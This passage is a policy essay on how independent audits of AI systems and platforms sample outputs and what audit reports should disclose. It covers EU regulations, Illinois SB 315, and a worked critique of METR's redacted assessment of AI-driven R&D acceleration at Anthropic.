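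The Commission's detailed audit rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, require auditors who use a sample to choose its size and method so that it is representative. This would rule out estimating a platform's overall error rate from a handful of famous mistakes. Where relevant, auditors should also allow for changes to the service during the year, for personalisation and for groups such as children. But the rules don't prescribe a particular sampling design, and an auditor can meet them without publishing each item's inclusion probability.

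Platforms must publish the audit reports but can remove confidential information. They have to send regulators the complete version and explain the cuts. Readers therefore depend on regulators to notice if a redaction hides a flaw in the sample.

Article 40 of the same Act lets researchers request the data they need to study a systemic risk, such as harm to children or to elections. A national regulator decides whether to approve the request. Most AI evaluators have no such option. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it lacks the data or if access would endanger security or confidential information. The researcher must be independent of commercial interests and make the results public free of charge. The article doesn't require a random sample, but a researcher could ask for one, and the regulator would decide whether to approve it.

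Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 91 allows it to demand documents and information. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access through the developer's programming interface or by other means, including the source code.

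Access to a model is enough for targeted tests, but the experts would also need a representative set of conversations to measure failures in real use. Article 92 has no rule for selecting prompts or outputs, and leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations to further legislation by the Commission.

A voluntary code of practice accompanies the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models commit to using qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. They also commit to monitoring models after release and giving some outside evaluators free access for that purpose. The code suggests sources for this monitoring, such as user feedback and incident reports, which can't show how common faults are.

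The code does require random selection in one place, a developer's reports to the EU's AI Office. These must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the office asks. This makes it harder to illustrate a test with only the best replies. But if 1% of a test's outputs were faulty, five random samples would include a faulty one only about 5% of the time. The samples also come from the developer's tests, so they provide no direct evidence about production traffic.

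Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. An annual audit requirement doesn't by itself determine which outputs the auditor reads. An auditor could check that a company followed its written safety procedures without sampling any conversations, which would provide useful evidence about compliance but not about the system's fault rate. For these audits to measure fault rates, someone will have to specify the population of outputs and the sampling method before the first audits begin.

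### What an audit report should disclose

A reader needs seven pieces of information to judge what an audit's selection of outputs can support:

1. The population, including the product, the dates and whether the auditor counted turns, conversations, users or tasks.
2. The exclusions, with the share of the population that each one removed.
3. The selection rule, including who wrote it and whether they had already seen any of the outputs.
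4. The inclusion probability of an output in each group. If the auditor doesn't know these, the report should give no estimate of prevalence without explaining what assumption replaces them.
5. The number of outputs reviewed and faults found in each group, and the number of users they came from.
6. The records that the auditor selected but could not obtain or judge, and how the calculation treated them.
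7. The people who could redact, delay or block the report, and what they changed.

The sixth item is easy to overlook. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as negative. A missing output that represents many others can matter as much as a single answer in a small survey.

In the earlier example of a million outputs, the auditor reviewed 1,000 of the 980,000 that the monitor had not flagged and found two faults. Each output in that sample represented 980. Suppose the company could not provide the records of two other outputs in the sample. Counting them as sound would leave the estimated prevalence of faults at 0.796%, while counting them as faulty would raise it to 0.992%. The audit report should give both figures, and readers should be suspicious if a company often loses records after learning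 which ones the auditor wants.

Most of this information takes little space. In that example, the auditor could report that it drew 1,000 outputs at random from 20,000 flagged ones and 1,000 from the 980,000 others, obtained all but two of these, and found 302 faults. It could add that the log excluded Temporary Chats, which made up an estimated 6% of use (an invented figure), and that the company could redact customers' details but not block publication. None of this would reveal a conversation or a trade secret.

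Embedded evaluators already plan to disclose some of the items on the list. Apollo has the right to explain its working conditions and their limits, and Transluce will document its own using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Both should help readers with the seventh item. But a report can fully describe the company's veto and still leave out how the evaluator picked the transcripts.

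### The list applied to METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test of the list, because METR had extensive access and was open about the restrictions. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The assessment relied on several kinds of internal evidence and was not an audit of sampled outputs, but readers face the same questions about selection.

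*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the work. A small team spent 11 weeks studying models' performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

| Item | What readers know | What they still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The main estimate concerns progress on well-defined tasks | Whether progress on messier work sped up as much |
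| Exclusions | METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models | What fuller access would have shown |
| Selection rule | The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks | Which analysis best represents Anthropic's research |
| Inclusion probabilities | METR interviewed about 15 employees | How common their views are in the company |
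| Number reviewed | The assessment drew on interviews, surveys and several sets of internal data | How strongly the withheld data supports the conclusion |
| Missing records | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Whether they would interpret that evidence as METR did |
| Veto | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Whether each redaction was necessary |

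Even if METR had chosen 15 employees to interview at random and all had agreed about something, up to 18% of the staff could have disagreed. If managers had suggested the names, there would be no such limit. Interviewing employees chosen for their expertise can still be the best way to learn how a research team works, as long as nobody treats the interviews as a poll.

The choice of benchmarks affected the estimate. Lorica reports that the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Readers can see how sensitive the estimate is because METR published the alternatives. Reporting only "twice as fast" would have given readers less information and made the estimate look more certain.

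The redactions are the biggest obstacle for outside readers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that much of the support for its conclusions is missing. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders might interpret that evidence differently, but they can't see it.

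In November 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. The company refused to give the committee the omitted information or the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

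Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did not use its redactions to suppress unwelcome conclusions. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company that could freely edit the conclusions might have removed the one about the threshold.

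Anthropic could also redact any non-public information from the assessment, whereas its October agreement with METR's embedded team lets it redact only narrow categories. Reports under the newer agreement may therefore reveal more. Those categories still include information about the design of Anthropic's models, so some of the most informative evidence could remain secret, but METR will be free to say whether it thinks each redaction was justified.
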